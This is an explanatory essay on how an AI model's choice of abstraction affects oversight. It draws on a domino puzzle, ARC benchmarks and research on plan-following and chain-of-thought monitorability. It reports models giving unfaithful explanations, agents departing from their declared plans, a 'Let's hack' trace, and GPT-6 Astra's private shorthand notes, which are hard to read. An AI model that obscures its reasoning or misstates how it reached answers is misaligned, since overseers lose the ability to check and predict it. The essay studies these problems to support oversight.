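# Does choosing the right level of abstraction make AI models easier or harder to oversee?

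## What choosing a level of abstraction means, and what an overseer checks

An abstraction is a description of a problem that keeps some features and drops the rest. A metro map keeps the order of the stations and the places where lines meet, and drops distances, bends and street names. The level of abstraction is how much detail a description keeps, and in what units. The same picture can be described as a grid of pixels, a handful of objects, or a single rule about how the objects move.

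AI models make this kind of choice whenever they work on a problem. A model that plays an unfamiliar game or repairs a program has to decide what to keep track of, and may use equations, a list of cases, a short program or a few words of its own. The choice matters to the overseer, who checks the work and may be a person or another AI system. The overseer can usually see the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the record a model leaves while working (written reasoning, notes, programs, actions). In models that reason at length, a large part of the trace is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer.

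A good choice of level can make a trace short enough for a person to check in a minute. It can also produce a trace that only a reader who already thinks in the same units can understand. An old domino puzzle is small enough to show both effects in full.

### The mutilated chessboard

The philosopher Max Black posed this puzzle in 1946. An 8×8 chessboard has two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the board exactly?

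The obvious method goes square by square. It lays a domino to the right from the first empty square, then moves on to the next empty square. When a square has no room for a domino, it backs up and tries laying an earlier one downward instead. A computer can run this search to the end and report that no arrangement works. The intact board has 12,988,816 tilings, and the search on the cut board goes through a great many partial arrangements that all fail. A printout of the search would be complete but too long for anyone to read usefully. A sensible overseer would instead check whether the program tries both directions at every square and whether it ever abandons a branch too early.

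The other method keeps only the colour of each square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one of each. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, so no tiling of this board exists.

That is a complete proof, and it takes less time to read than the search takes to describe. But the reader still has to check that colour is a sound thing to keep, and this step is easy to skip. The question never mentions colour, and a bare wooden board would have the same answer. Keeping colour is sound because every legal placement, anywhere on the board and in either direction, covers one square of each colour. Any tiling of the real board would therefore give equal counts, so unequal counts rule a tiling out. The proof depends on this link between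 the full problem and the simplified one, and the arithmetic is trivial by comparison.

If the rows are coloured in alternating stripes instead, the missing corners lie in rows 1 and 8, which have different colours, so 31 squares of each colour remain. These equal counts don't show whether a tiling exists, because the link between colours and dominoes is gone. A horizontal domino now covers two squares of the same colour, while a vertical one covers one of each. The stripes keep as much detail as the chequered pattern, one of two colours per square, but they don't help answer the question. Choosing a level of abstraction well means picking the right features as well as the right amount of detail.

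### The value of a representation

Mark Ho and colleagues proposed a formula for a good choice in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), a study of human planning that *Nature* published in 2022. They use the word construal for a simplified version of a task, and they define the value of representation of a construal *c* as

VOR(*c*) = U(π_c) − C(*c*)

Here π_c is the plan a person makes using the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out, and C(*c*) is the mental cost of the construal. Ho and colleagues set this cost equal to the number of effects the construal includes, such as "this wall blocks the way". The intuition is that a construal with more effects would take a longer program to write down.

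Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. A man has to cross a dark room with seven pieces of furniture, two of them in his path. A safe crossing scores 10 points, and he loses 1 point for each piece he keeps in mind. He scores 10 − 2 = 8 if he attends to the two in his path, and 10 − 7 = 3 if he attends to all seven. If he attends to none, he walks into a table and scores perhaps 1. The best construal therefore includes only the two pieces in his path.

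Now suppose a colleague has to approve the route before he sets off. The plan mentions only two pieces of furniture, so she must check that the other five don't matter. Unless she has a shortcut, she has to look at them, which means that leaving them out saves work for him but not for her. If we subtract 2 for each omitted piece she has to rule out, and nothing extra for the pieces already in the plan, the two-piece plan falls from 8 to −2. The seven-piece plan stays at 3 and is now better for the two of them together.

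The formula doesn't include the effort someone else would spend on checking, which is reasonable because the study is about how people plan, not how others audit them. A third term would be easy to add on paper, but its size would depend on who does the checking. A chess player can verify the colour argument with almost no effort, while someone who has never seen a chequered board would need more.

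### A level can fit the task without suiting the reader

"The right level of abstraction" can mean a level that fits the task or a level that the overseer shares, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. A level fits the task when the description keeps what the answer depends on and drops enough of the rest to make the work manageable. An overseer shares the level when they already understand its units and how those units relate to the problem. The chessboard provides an example of every combination of fit and sharing.

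| | The overseer shares the level | The overseer does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| **The level fits the task** | "Each domino covers one black and one white square, and 32 and 30 remain." | "The grid graph's two vertex classes have 32 and 30 members, so it has no perfect matching", for a reader who has never met graph theory. |
| **The level does not fit the task** | A log, in plain English, of every domino the search laid down and took up again. | The same log as a column of 62-digit binary numbers, one digit per square. |

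Both entries in the top row are the same proof. A few hours with a textbook would move the reader from the right-hand entry to the left-hand one, so whether an overseer shares a level can change while the level stays the same. The plain-English log poses a different problem. Each line is easy to understand, but an overseer who samples fifty lines and understands them all still knows almost nothing about whether the search was complete.

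### Three questions for the overseer

An overseer reading a trace checks whether they can follow it, whether it produced the answer, and whether it will hold in new cases.

**Can I follow it?** A trace is legible when its intended reader can follow it, so legibility depends on the reader as well as the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, gives a reason to expect legible reasoning from current models: training on human text leaves them with a strong habit of using words roughly as people do. The paper also argues that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, because the text is the only route by which later layers of the network can feed earlier ones. The model therefore needs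 its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks. On easier tasks it may only tend to write its reasoning down, which gives an overseer less to rely on. Even when the model needs the text, this guarantees only that some of its reasoning appears there, and does not guarantee that future models will keep writing in a way people understand.

An overseer also checks whether a trace, or a rule that a model states, is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model runs the domino search, finds no tiling, and then writes out the colour argument as its explanation. The proof is valid, but the trace is unfaithful because the answer came from the search. This does little harm in mathematics, since a proof can be checked without knowing how the model reached its answer. It does more harm when the model has turned down a loan application or deleted a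 file, because the overseer will use the stated reason to predict what the model does next time. One test that Korbak and colleagues describe is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the written reasoning probably had little effect on the answer.

The paper treats such tests as a stand-in for monitorability, a broader property that describes how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. Test results and monitorability can differ. A trace may leave out most of the network's computation but still include a line such as "Let's hack", which is enough for a monitor. Another trace may be accurate in what it includes but omit the step that mattered. The paper therefore also recommends measuring monitorability directly, by counting how often monitors catch misbehaving agents in test environments.

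**Will it hold in new cases?** For a chessboard missing any two squares, the colour count gives an exact answer, because a tiling exists exactly when the missing squares differ in colour. Someone could test the rule "equal counts mean a tiling exists" on every such board and find no exception. But the rule can fail when four squares are missing. Suppose they are the two neighbours of one corner, which share a colour, and two squares of the corner's own colour from the far side of the board. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner because both its neighbours are gone. The rule was legible, and a solver using it would have reported its method faithfully, but it fails here because position, which the colour description leaves out, now matters. Models can make a similar mistake by settling on a rule that fits every worked example but relies on features the puzzle's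 designers considered irrelevant.

### ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 games

Choosing the level of abstraction is most of the problem in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a family of tests that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30×30 cells and ten colours. A hidden rule turns each input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. If the rule is "keep only the largest shape", a cell-by-cell description lists hundreds of colour changes, while a description in terms of shapes takes five words. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist or that shapes can be symmetrical. A solver gets credit for the correct output grid and does not have to state the rule.

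ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, uses rules with several steps. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the original set. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover from the results how the game works and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, compares the player to a physicist, who must decide what a law is about before writing it down. The player must likewise decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties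 make up the state of the game. In the paper's system, the model then writes the game's law as a program.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels weigh more. Because the baseline covers only testers who finished the level, an ordinary person can fall well short of 100%: OpenAI, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

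When the games came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Scores have since risen nearly to the maximum, though they depend a good deal on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it has. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, which testers can read. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests, which testers cannot see. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* page with the Standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

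| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Systems that run offline on modest hardware are not far behind. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card within nine hours. As they play, those agents keep files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses, which an overseer could read.

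The score, RHAE, doesn't reward such a record. It counts moves in the game and ignores reasoning steps and tool calls, so it measures whether a model's picture of the game fits the task but not the effort required of a reader, much as the value-of-representation formula does. People have to read the reasoning separately, as the foundation's staff did in May 2026 for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, when they went through 160 replays and compared each action with the model's reasoning.

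Later models have made that work harder in at least one respect. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the Standard harness in September, invented a private shorthand for its notes, as ARC Prize describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms that the notes identify by colour number. Another note contains "hub q2", which ARC Prize interprets as a rotation setting. A patient reader can work out the shorthand with the replay open alongside, but it would be hard to tell from the notes alone whether "hub q2" was a place, a setting or a mistake.

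## How models learn to choose an abstraction

GPT-6 Astra's shorthand was useful to the model that wrote it. Whether a model's descriptions are also useful to a reader depends partly on what training rewarded. Training can reward a description for helping a solver reach the right answer, or for resembling a description that people already use.

### Rewarding an abstraction that helps a solver

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained two language models as a pair. The abstraction generator reads a problem and writes a short text on how to approach it, such as a technique, a useful lemma or a warning about a common mistake. The solver reads the problem and this text, then writes a full solution. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

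One example comes from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. The problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. There are 15 divisors, so there are 32,768 subsets. The generator's abstraction replaces each divisor with its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the divisor 45 becomes (2, 1), and the condition becomes "the largest exponent of 3 is 4 and the largest exponent of 5 is 2". This makes the count short. Twelve divisors lack the factor 3⁴, ten lack 5², and eight lack both, so 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 subsets qualify, and the probability is 109/128.

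An overseer could check this plan in a few minutes and would find a mistake in it. In its example with the number 200, every valid subset is supposed to contain 8, 25 or 200. But {40, 50} is valid, because its least common multiple is 200, and it contains none of the three. The solver used the plan's general idea, which is right, and stated the condition for 2025 correctly, so an error in the plan doesn't necessarily carry over to the solution.

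The generator's reward is the solver's average accuracy:

*r*(*x*, *z*) = E[Acc(*y*, *a*)], with *y* drawn from π_sol(· | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the problem, *z* the abstraction, *y* a solution that the solver π_sol writes after reading both, and *a* the correct answer. Acc is 1 if the solution ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts, the abstraction's reward is 0.75. The solver's own reward is Acc.

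Qu and colleagues list three ways this can go wrong. The generator may solve the problem itself and pass the answer to the solver, which earns full reward but isn't an abstraction. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, every abstraction gets the same reward, so the generator learns nothing. And the solver may learn to ignore the abstraction, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the solver used it.

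To prevent leaks, they tell the generator not to reveal the solution and have another language model look for the answer in its text. For the examples used to start training, they also gave a model the abstraction without the problem, sampled 16 answers and confirmed that none was correct. This second check would catch "the answer is 237", which is the correct answer to the AIME problem here. It might miss "the probability is 109/128", since nothing in that statement shows that the answer is the sum of 109 and 128.

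To keep the solver from ignoring abstractions, Qu and colleagues mix in problems without them and set the reward on those problems to zero. A separate penalty keeps the solver close to its original behaviour, so it can gain only by doing better when an abstraction is present. They call this step critical, but their own comparison suggests that zeroing the rewards has a modest effect on accuracy, with the AIME score rising from 36.51% to 37.50%. Training on easy problems before harder ones then raised the score to 42.45%.

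The table shows how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, did on AIME 2025 before training, after training with DAPO (a reinforcement-learning method for long chains of thought) and after training with RLAD.

| Training | No abstraction | Average over four abstractions | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.75% | 36.25% | 40.00% |
| DAPO | 37.92% | 34.90% | 39.79% |
| RLAD | 38.04% | 42.45% | 48.33% |

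The paper's main reported result is an average gain of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, which is hard to find in these numbers. RLAD's score of 42.45% is 12% better in relative terms than DAPO without abstractions and 22% better than DAPO with them. The closest match is a 43% gain for the best of four abstractions over the untrained model, but picking the best of four requires knowing the correct answers. The comparison along the bottom row is more informative. Without an abstraction, the RLAD solver does about as well as the DAPO solver, so nearly all of its advantage on this test comes from having an abstraction to read.

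The ARC result isolates the effect of the abstraction text even better, because the solver (Qwen3-4B) received no extra training. On 90 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a related collection, abstractions raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt (pass@1) from 14.0% to 18.0%, and the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) from 24.7% to 33.2%.

In tests on grade-school problems, very short abstractions did not help. Only long, detailed ones from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, improved accuracy consistently. One short hint, for a problem about a train overtaking a running man, is to think about the difference between their speeds. The hint takes a few seconds to read, but it gives the solver little to work with and an overseer little to check.

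The reward does not favour text that a person can follow. Qu and colleagues write that their way of generating abstractions is "neither hand-engineered for interpretability" nor guided by any similar heuristic. They had o4-mini sort the abstractions into types and found that training noticeably increased the share of "blind-follow" abstractions, which are procedures that a solver can carry out without further insight. A reader can confirm every step of such a procedure and still not know why it suits the problem. The colour argument for the chessboard would fall under a different type, the structural shortcut, and most of its text explains why it works.

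A model outside the trained pair can also use the abstractions. When o4-mini read abstractions from the small trained generator, its accuracy rose from 80.38% to 85.83%. However, the generator had first learned from abstractions that o4-mini wrote, which weakens this as evidence that models in general can read them. The plan exists separately only because there are two models. When Qu and colleagues tried to train one model for both jobs, it quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions.

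### Rewarding closeness to a reference

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, score the abstraction itself. They start from a weakness of small models, which often solve a school word problem and then fail when someone changes its names and numbers. Suppose Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. Their method finds Jung's age in four steps:

1. A language model replaces the numbers in the question with symbols, so 12 becomes in0 and 2 becomes in1.
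2. The trained model breaks the question into sub-questions and answers them in words, marking each calculation, here in0 + in1 = out0.
3. A script collects the marked calculations, which together form the abstraction.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and returns 14.

The model earns a fixed reward if the result is correct, plus a second reward for resembling a reference abstraction:

*r*_symbolic = *r*_max × (1 − EditDistance(*Ã*, *A*) / length of the longer one)

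*Ã* is the model's abstraction and *A* the reference, both split into symbols. The edit distance counts the symbol insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If the reference is in0 + in1 = out0 and the model writes in0 − in1 = out0, one of five symbols is wrong and the model earns 0.8 of the maximum. If it writes in1 + in0 = out0, which is correct, two symbols differ and it earns only 0.6. The reward for a correct answer can offset this gap, but the distance reward alone is higher for a wrong formula in the expected form than for a correct one in another form.

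The method made small models more robust. With both names and numbers changed, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 44.6% of problems correctly, compared with 34.0% when it was given eight worked examples instead. Without the distance reward, it answered only 37.6% correctly. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly worse on the original problems, scoring 89.2% compared with 91.8% with worked examples, but its score on problems with an irrelevant fact added rose from 76.3% to 82.3%.

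For a reader, the important difference from RLAD is that Gao and colleagues took their references from existing worked solutions to school problems, which a larger model rewrote. Their reward therefore favours abstractions in a form that people who know school algebra already share. RLAD's reward accepts any text that raises accuracy, whether or not a person shares its level of abstraction. But a reward based on closeness to a reference can't be used for a problem that nobody has solved, and where a better description than the usual one exists, it steers the model away from the better description.

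Ordinary language helped the model as well as the reader. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write the formulas without the surrounding explanation, its accuracy on the altered problems fell from 44.6% to 23.1%. They suspect that models have been trained on too little multi-step reasoning in bare symbols. If so, words may help less when a model has been trained on more of it.

### Staying with one description or switching

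Both methods aim for a good abstraction before the solution begins. On ARC puzzles, committing to one seems to lower scores. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that systems locked into a single representation, such as objects or regions, scored about 25 percentage points lower. Systems that kept several candidate representations scored 20 to 30 points higher than those with one. The systems also differ in size, search and training, so the representation may account for only part of the gap. Keeping several candidates also gives overseers more work, because they have to find out which one produced the answer.

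A solver could instead start with one approach and drop it if it fails. Reasoning models sometimes appear to do this when they write phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes of strategy in more than a million reasoning traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. GPT-4o labelled the traces, and on the mathematics problems its labels agreed well with the majority vote of human readers.

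Changes of strategy appeared in about 6.31% of traces and did not become more common as training went on. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. That comparison exaggerates the harm because more than four in five of the changes came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved with or without a change. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and among attempts at the same problem, a change was associated with accuracy about 8 points lower. In crosswords, traces with a change were correct more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but after accounting for which clues were involved, that difference could be due to chance.

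A model that is getting nowhere has more reason to change strategy, so the change may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Prompting a model to reconsider did raise accuracy, from 32.2% to 40.6%, when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reran each mathematics problem with an added instruction to think it through afresh. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong.

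A visible change of approach is therefore a reason for an overseer to read more closely. The study covers small models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and it can detect only changes that the model puts into words. A model may also switch descriptions silently, leaving the old plan at the top of the trace while the solution follows another.

### Whether solvers follow the plan they state

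A stated abstraction gives an overseer something short to check before the long solution. This saves work only if the solver then follows it.

The most encouraging figures come from short tasks. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on speech models, reports a test on 300 dialogue examples that each pair a written plan with a response. An AI judge found that 91.3% of the responses fully carried out their plan. When the researchers paired plans with responses from other examples, the share fell to 6.0%, so the plans were too specific for most responses to carry out by chance. In a similar test of RLAD's solvers, o4-mini judged 200 pairs and found that solutions matched the abstraction the solver had read more often than they matched an unrelated one. However, both tests measure resemblance, and a response can resemble a plan that didn't influence it.

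Results are much worse on longer tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, where the model picks one action at a time and sees the result. A run counted as following the plan if it completed every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. On household simulations, web tasks and software repairs, 22–45% of runs followed the plan, though one model's share was only 12% on software repairs. On a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks, the share was 42–68%.

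The models followed longer plans much less often. In the household simulation, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of these departures were probably sensible reactions to surprises, which the measure counts as failures. The measure is also noisy. Two people who read 100 runs agreed only weakly on whether the model had followed its plan (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the automatic check agreed with them about as weakly. This is discouraging because an overseer would have to make the same judgement.

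In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' plans to test directly whether the plans influence the answers. They chose tasks in which an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, fully determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of weighted true-or-false items and then giving a score. The researchers flip one item, return the checklist to the model and ask for the score again. If the item was worth two points, the score should change by two.

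They report the gap

Δ = *F*_ID − *F*_Strong

where *F*_ID is the share of cases in which the model's answer follows from its own structure, and *F*_Strong is the share in which this holds both before and after the edit. Across 12 models, Δ averaged 18–23 percentage points on three of the four datasets. On fact-checking, answers matched the model's own checklist 72% of the time, but only 49% of cases also passed after the edit. An overseer who merely compared checklist and verdict would have seen the first number.

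The gap was widest on tasks the model could do without using the structure. In one task, the model traces a short program line by line and then predicts its output, but a capable model can predict the output without the trace. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, fell from 74% to 16% on this task, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B fell from 32% to 22%. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that written reasoning is most dependable when the task is too hard to do without it.

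The models followed edits that introduced an error into the trace more often than edits that corrected one. Ignoring an edit could be justified when it makes the trace false, but a model that ignored edits for that reason would show the opposite pattern. However, the corrections applied only to cases the model had already got wrong, and those cases may have been harder.

Telling the models more forcefully to follow the structure barely helped. Having the model pass its checklist to a tool that calculated the result worked far better, cutting the gap to below 3 points in most cases. AbstRaL's equation solver has the same advantage because the formula an overseer reads is the one that produced the number, although the overseer may still not be able to tell from the trace why the model chose that formula.

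Oota and colleagues applied the idea to whole plans, using software that gives the model one declared step at a time. This guarantees the order of the steps, and it also improved results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 48% of household tasks when it was only shown its plan, and in 84% when software led it through a plan of goals and sub-goals. A version that tried several plans and kept the best run reached 92%, though it had extra attempts. But the goal-and-sub-goal plans had 10–13 steps, and the models completed every step before the budget ran out in only 30–41% of tasks.

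An AI judge's ratings of the household plans, on a quality scale from 0 to 3, were also poor predictors of whether the task succeeded (the correlation was at most 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). DeepSeek's step-by-step plans had an average rating of 2.84 and succeeded in 64% of tasks, while the plans it wrote when it could try several averaged 2.53 and succeeded in 91%. Most average ratings fell between 2.4 and 2.9, so the judge may have been too generous to tell good plans from bad ones.

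## What the rules that models state reveal

A stated rule is easier to test than a plan, because an overseer who reads a plan has to wait for the rest of the trace to see whether the model carries it out. If a model writes that the rule of a puzzle is "remove the top and bottom objects", a reader can check whether that rule reproduces the worked examples and then try it on new cases.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected rules of this kind from three models and read them by hand. The 2025 models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They were tested on ConceptARC, an easier variant of ARC whose 480 tasks cover 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". In the text version, a model received each grid as rows of digits that stood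 for colours, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. In the image version, it received coloured pictures. In both versions, its answer contained a rule in plain English and the finished grid. The rule was separate from the chain of thought.

The team sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept that the task's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits every worked example but relies on something else. An incorrect rule fails on at least one worked example. One person classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. Four people also classified 192 rules independently, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Their kappa was 0.70, twice the 0.35 that human readers reached when they judged whether agents had followed their plans. The study, revised in October 2026, also includes rules that people wrote for the same tasks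 in an earlier experiment.

### Four rules for one puzzle

In one task, each example shows several coloured shapes, and the output is the same picture without the top and bottom ones. The solvers described it in these ways:

| Solver | Rule, in brief | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove only the top object and the bottom object. | Intended |
| Claude | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions and keep the others. | Intended |
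| Gemini | Sort the shapes by number of cells, then by colour number, and remove the first two. | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape that has the smallest size. | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits the examples because the top and bottom shapes there happen to come first in its sorted list. Suppose a new picture has a red shape of four cells at the top, a blue one of six in the middle and a green one of nine at the bottom. The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, red and green, while Gemini's removes the first two in its list, red and blue. Gemini's rule also breaks ties in size by colour number, so a blue shape (colour 1) goes before a red one (colour 2). If the colours were numbered differently, the same picture could have a different answer. Gemini's grid for the test picture was wrong.

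o3's rule gives the same result as Gemini's only when exactly two shapes share the smallest size. Since o3's rule fails on the worked examples and Gemini's does not, at least one example must break that condition. An overseer could find this mistake without knowing the intended rule, just by applying o3's rule to the examples. Gemini's rule passes that check. To object to it, an overseer has to suspect that position matters and size doesn't, which is easy for someone who already thinks of the picture as objects arranged in space.

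In both cases the overseer would have noticed a wrong grid anyway. Another task shows a row of colours and asks for the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort their numbers and return the second smallest. This gives the correct answer, 3, for the row 1, 3, 7, but it also gives 3 for the row 3, 1, 7, where the middle colour is 1. Claude's grid was correct on the test, so it counts as a success in the ARC score. Gemini stated almost the same rule and also got the grid right.

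### Right answers with the wrong rule

The next table covers the text version, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last four columns divide each solver's correct grids by the type of rule given with them.

| Solver | Tasks with a correct grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
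| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure rises to 9% if we leave out rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. o3 scored slightly higher than people on these tasks.

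Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stood for colours. In one "above and below" task, o3 wrote a rule about the largest colour number, which worked because the odd colour out happened to have the higher number in both examples. Other rules used a feature that tends to accompany the right one. For a task about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works on the examples because overlap hides parts of the lower shapes. Beger and colleagues note that it would also work on the task's other test grids, so testing with those grids would not have exposed the rule, but anyone who reads the rule can see that it doesn't mention which shape covers which.

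Some rules were much harder to read. For a task that asks for one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that removes the background from each row, finds the shortest repeating stretch, trims the rows to match, and then does something similar vertically. The procedure works on the examples, but a patient reader could follow each step without noticing that it amounts to "find the repeated object".

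The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because people saw pictures and had no colour numbers to exploit. But the colour numbers can't be the whole explanation, since 30% of o3's correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule when it worked from images. Some of those rules may be odd because o3 misread the picture. Claude and Gemini solved too few image tasks (33 and 28) for their shares to mean much.

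The researchers also ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, in which they replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?". This leaves the puzzle unchanged. Accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another, and on ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 15%. The researchers suspect that models have adapted to the usual encoding through training on ARC tasks. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to work with, so shortcuts may not account for the whole drop.

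### Wrong answers with the right rule

With images, all three models scored far lower, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of tasks and produced the right grid on 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%.

On roughly 20% of all tasks, o3 stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong, and on another 9% it got the grid right but stated some other rule. These mismatches partly cancel out, so the gap of about 11 points understates how often o3 got only one of the two right.

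Most of the first group probably reflects trouble with seeing or drawing. Models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Visual errors of this kind appeared in about half of o3's image solutions and 77% of Gemini's. Python, which let the models read the grid with image-processing software, raised o3's image accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, while more reasoning without Python made no real difference. A developer who saw only the low score might try to improve the model's reasoning, but the rules suggest that the problem is its visual perception.

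### Why agreement with the output is weak evidence

All of this assumes that the stated rule is related to how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing rules with grids by hand. The rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they examined for every model, with both text and images, and in 98.1% for o3 with text. They conclude that the rules are a reasonable guide to the models' reasoning.

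The check rules out one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model states one rule and visibly does something else, but it can't distinguish two rules that give the same output. For the row 1, 3, 7, "take the middle colour" and "take the second-smallest number" both produce 3, so a model that used the second rule and reported the first would pass. The model also finishes its hidden reasoning before it writes either the rule or the grid, so both could come from some other process, such as comparison with similar examples. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that language models often make such comparisons on rule-finding tasks and are poor at deriving a rule and then applying it. A stronger test would be to change the stated rule and see whether the grid changes too, as Somov and colleagues did with checklists.

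Odd stated rules are probably more trustworthy than conventional ones. A model that took the middle colour seems unlikely to report a procedure about frequencies and sorted numbers. But a model that used a strange shortcut might well report "take the middle colour", since people describe such puzzles that way in the text it learned from. If so, the 27% is more likely too low than too high, though nobody has measured this.

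In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models keep to their own rules. They took line drawings and coloured in anything from none to all of the object. They asked models what share of an object has to be red before it counts as red, and then asked what colour the object in the picture was. There is no right answer, so a model can fail only by contradicting itself. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a well-known colour. In one trace, it set a threshold of 50% and noted that the apple was mostly white, but still answered "red".

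GPT-5-mini could estimate the coloured share accurately when asked, so misjudging that share doesn't explain why it broke its rule. At equal coloured shares, all five models followed their rules less often for familiar objects in their usual colours, such as apples, than for plain shapes. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models' knowledge of the objects' usual colours apparently overrode their rules.

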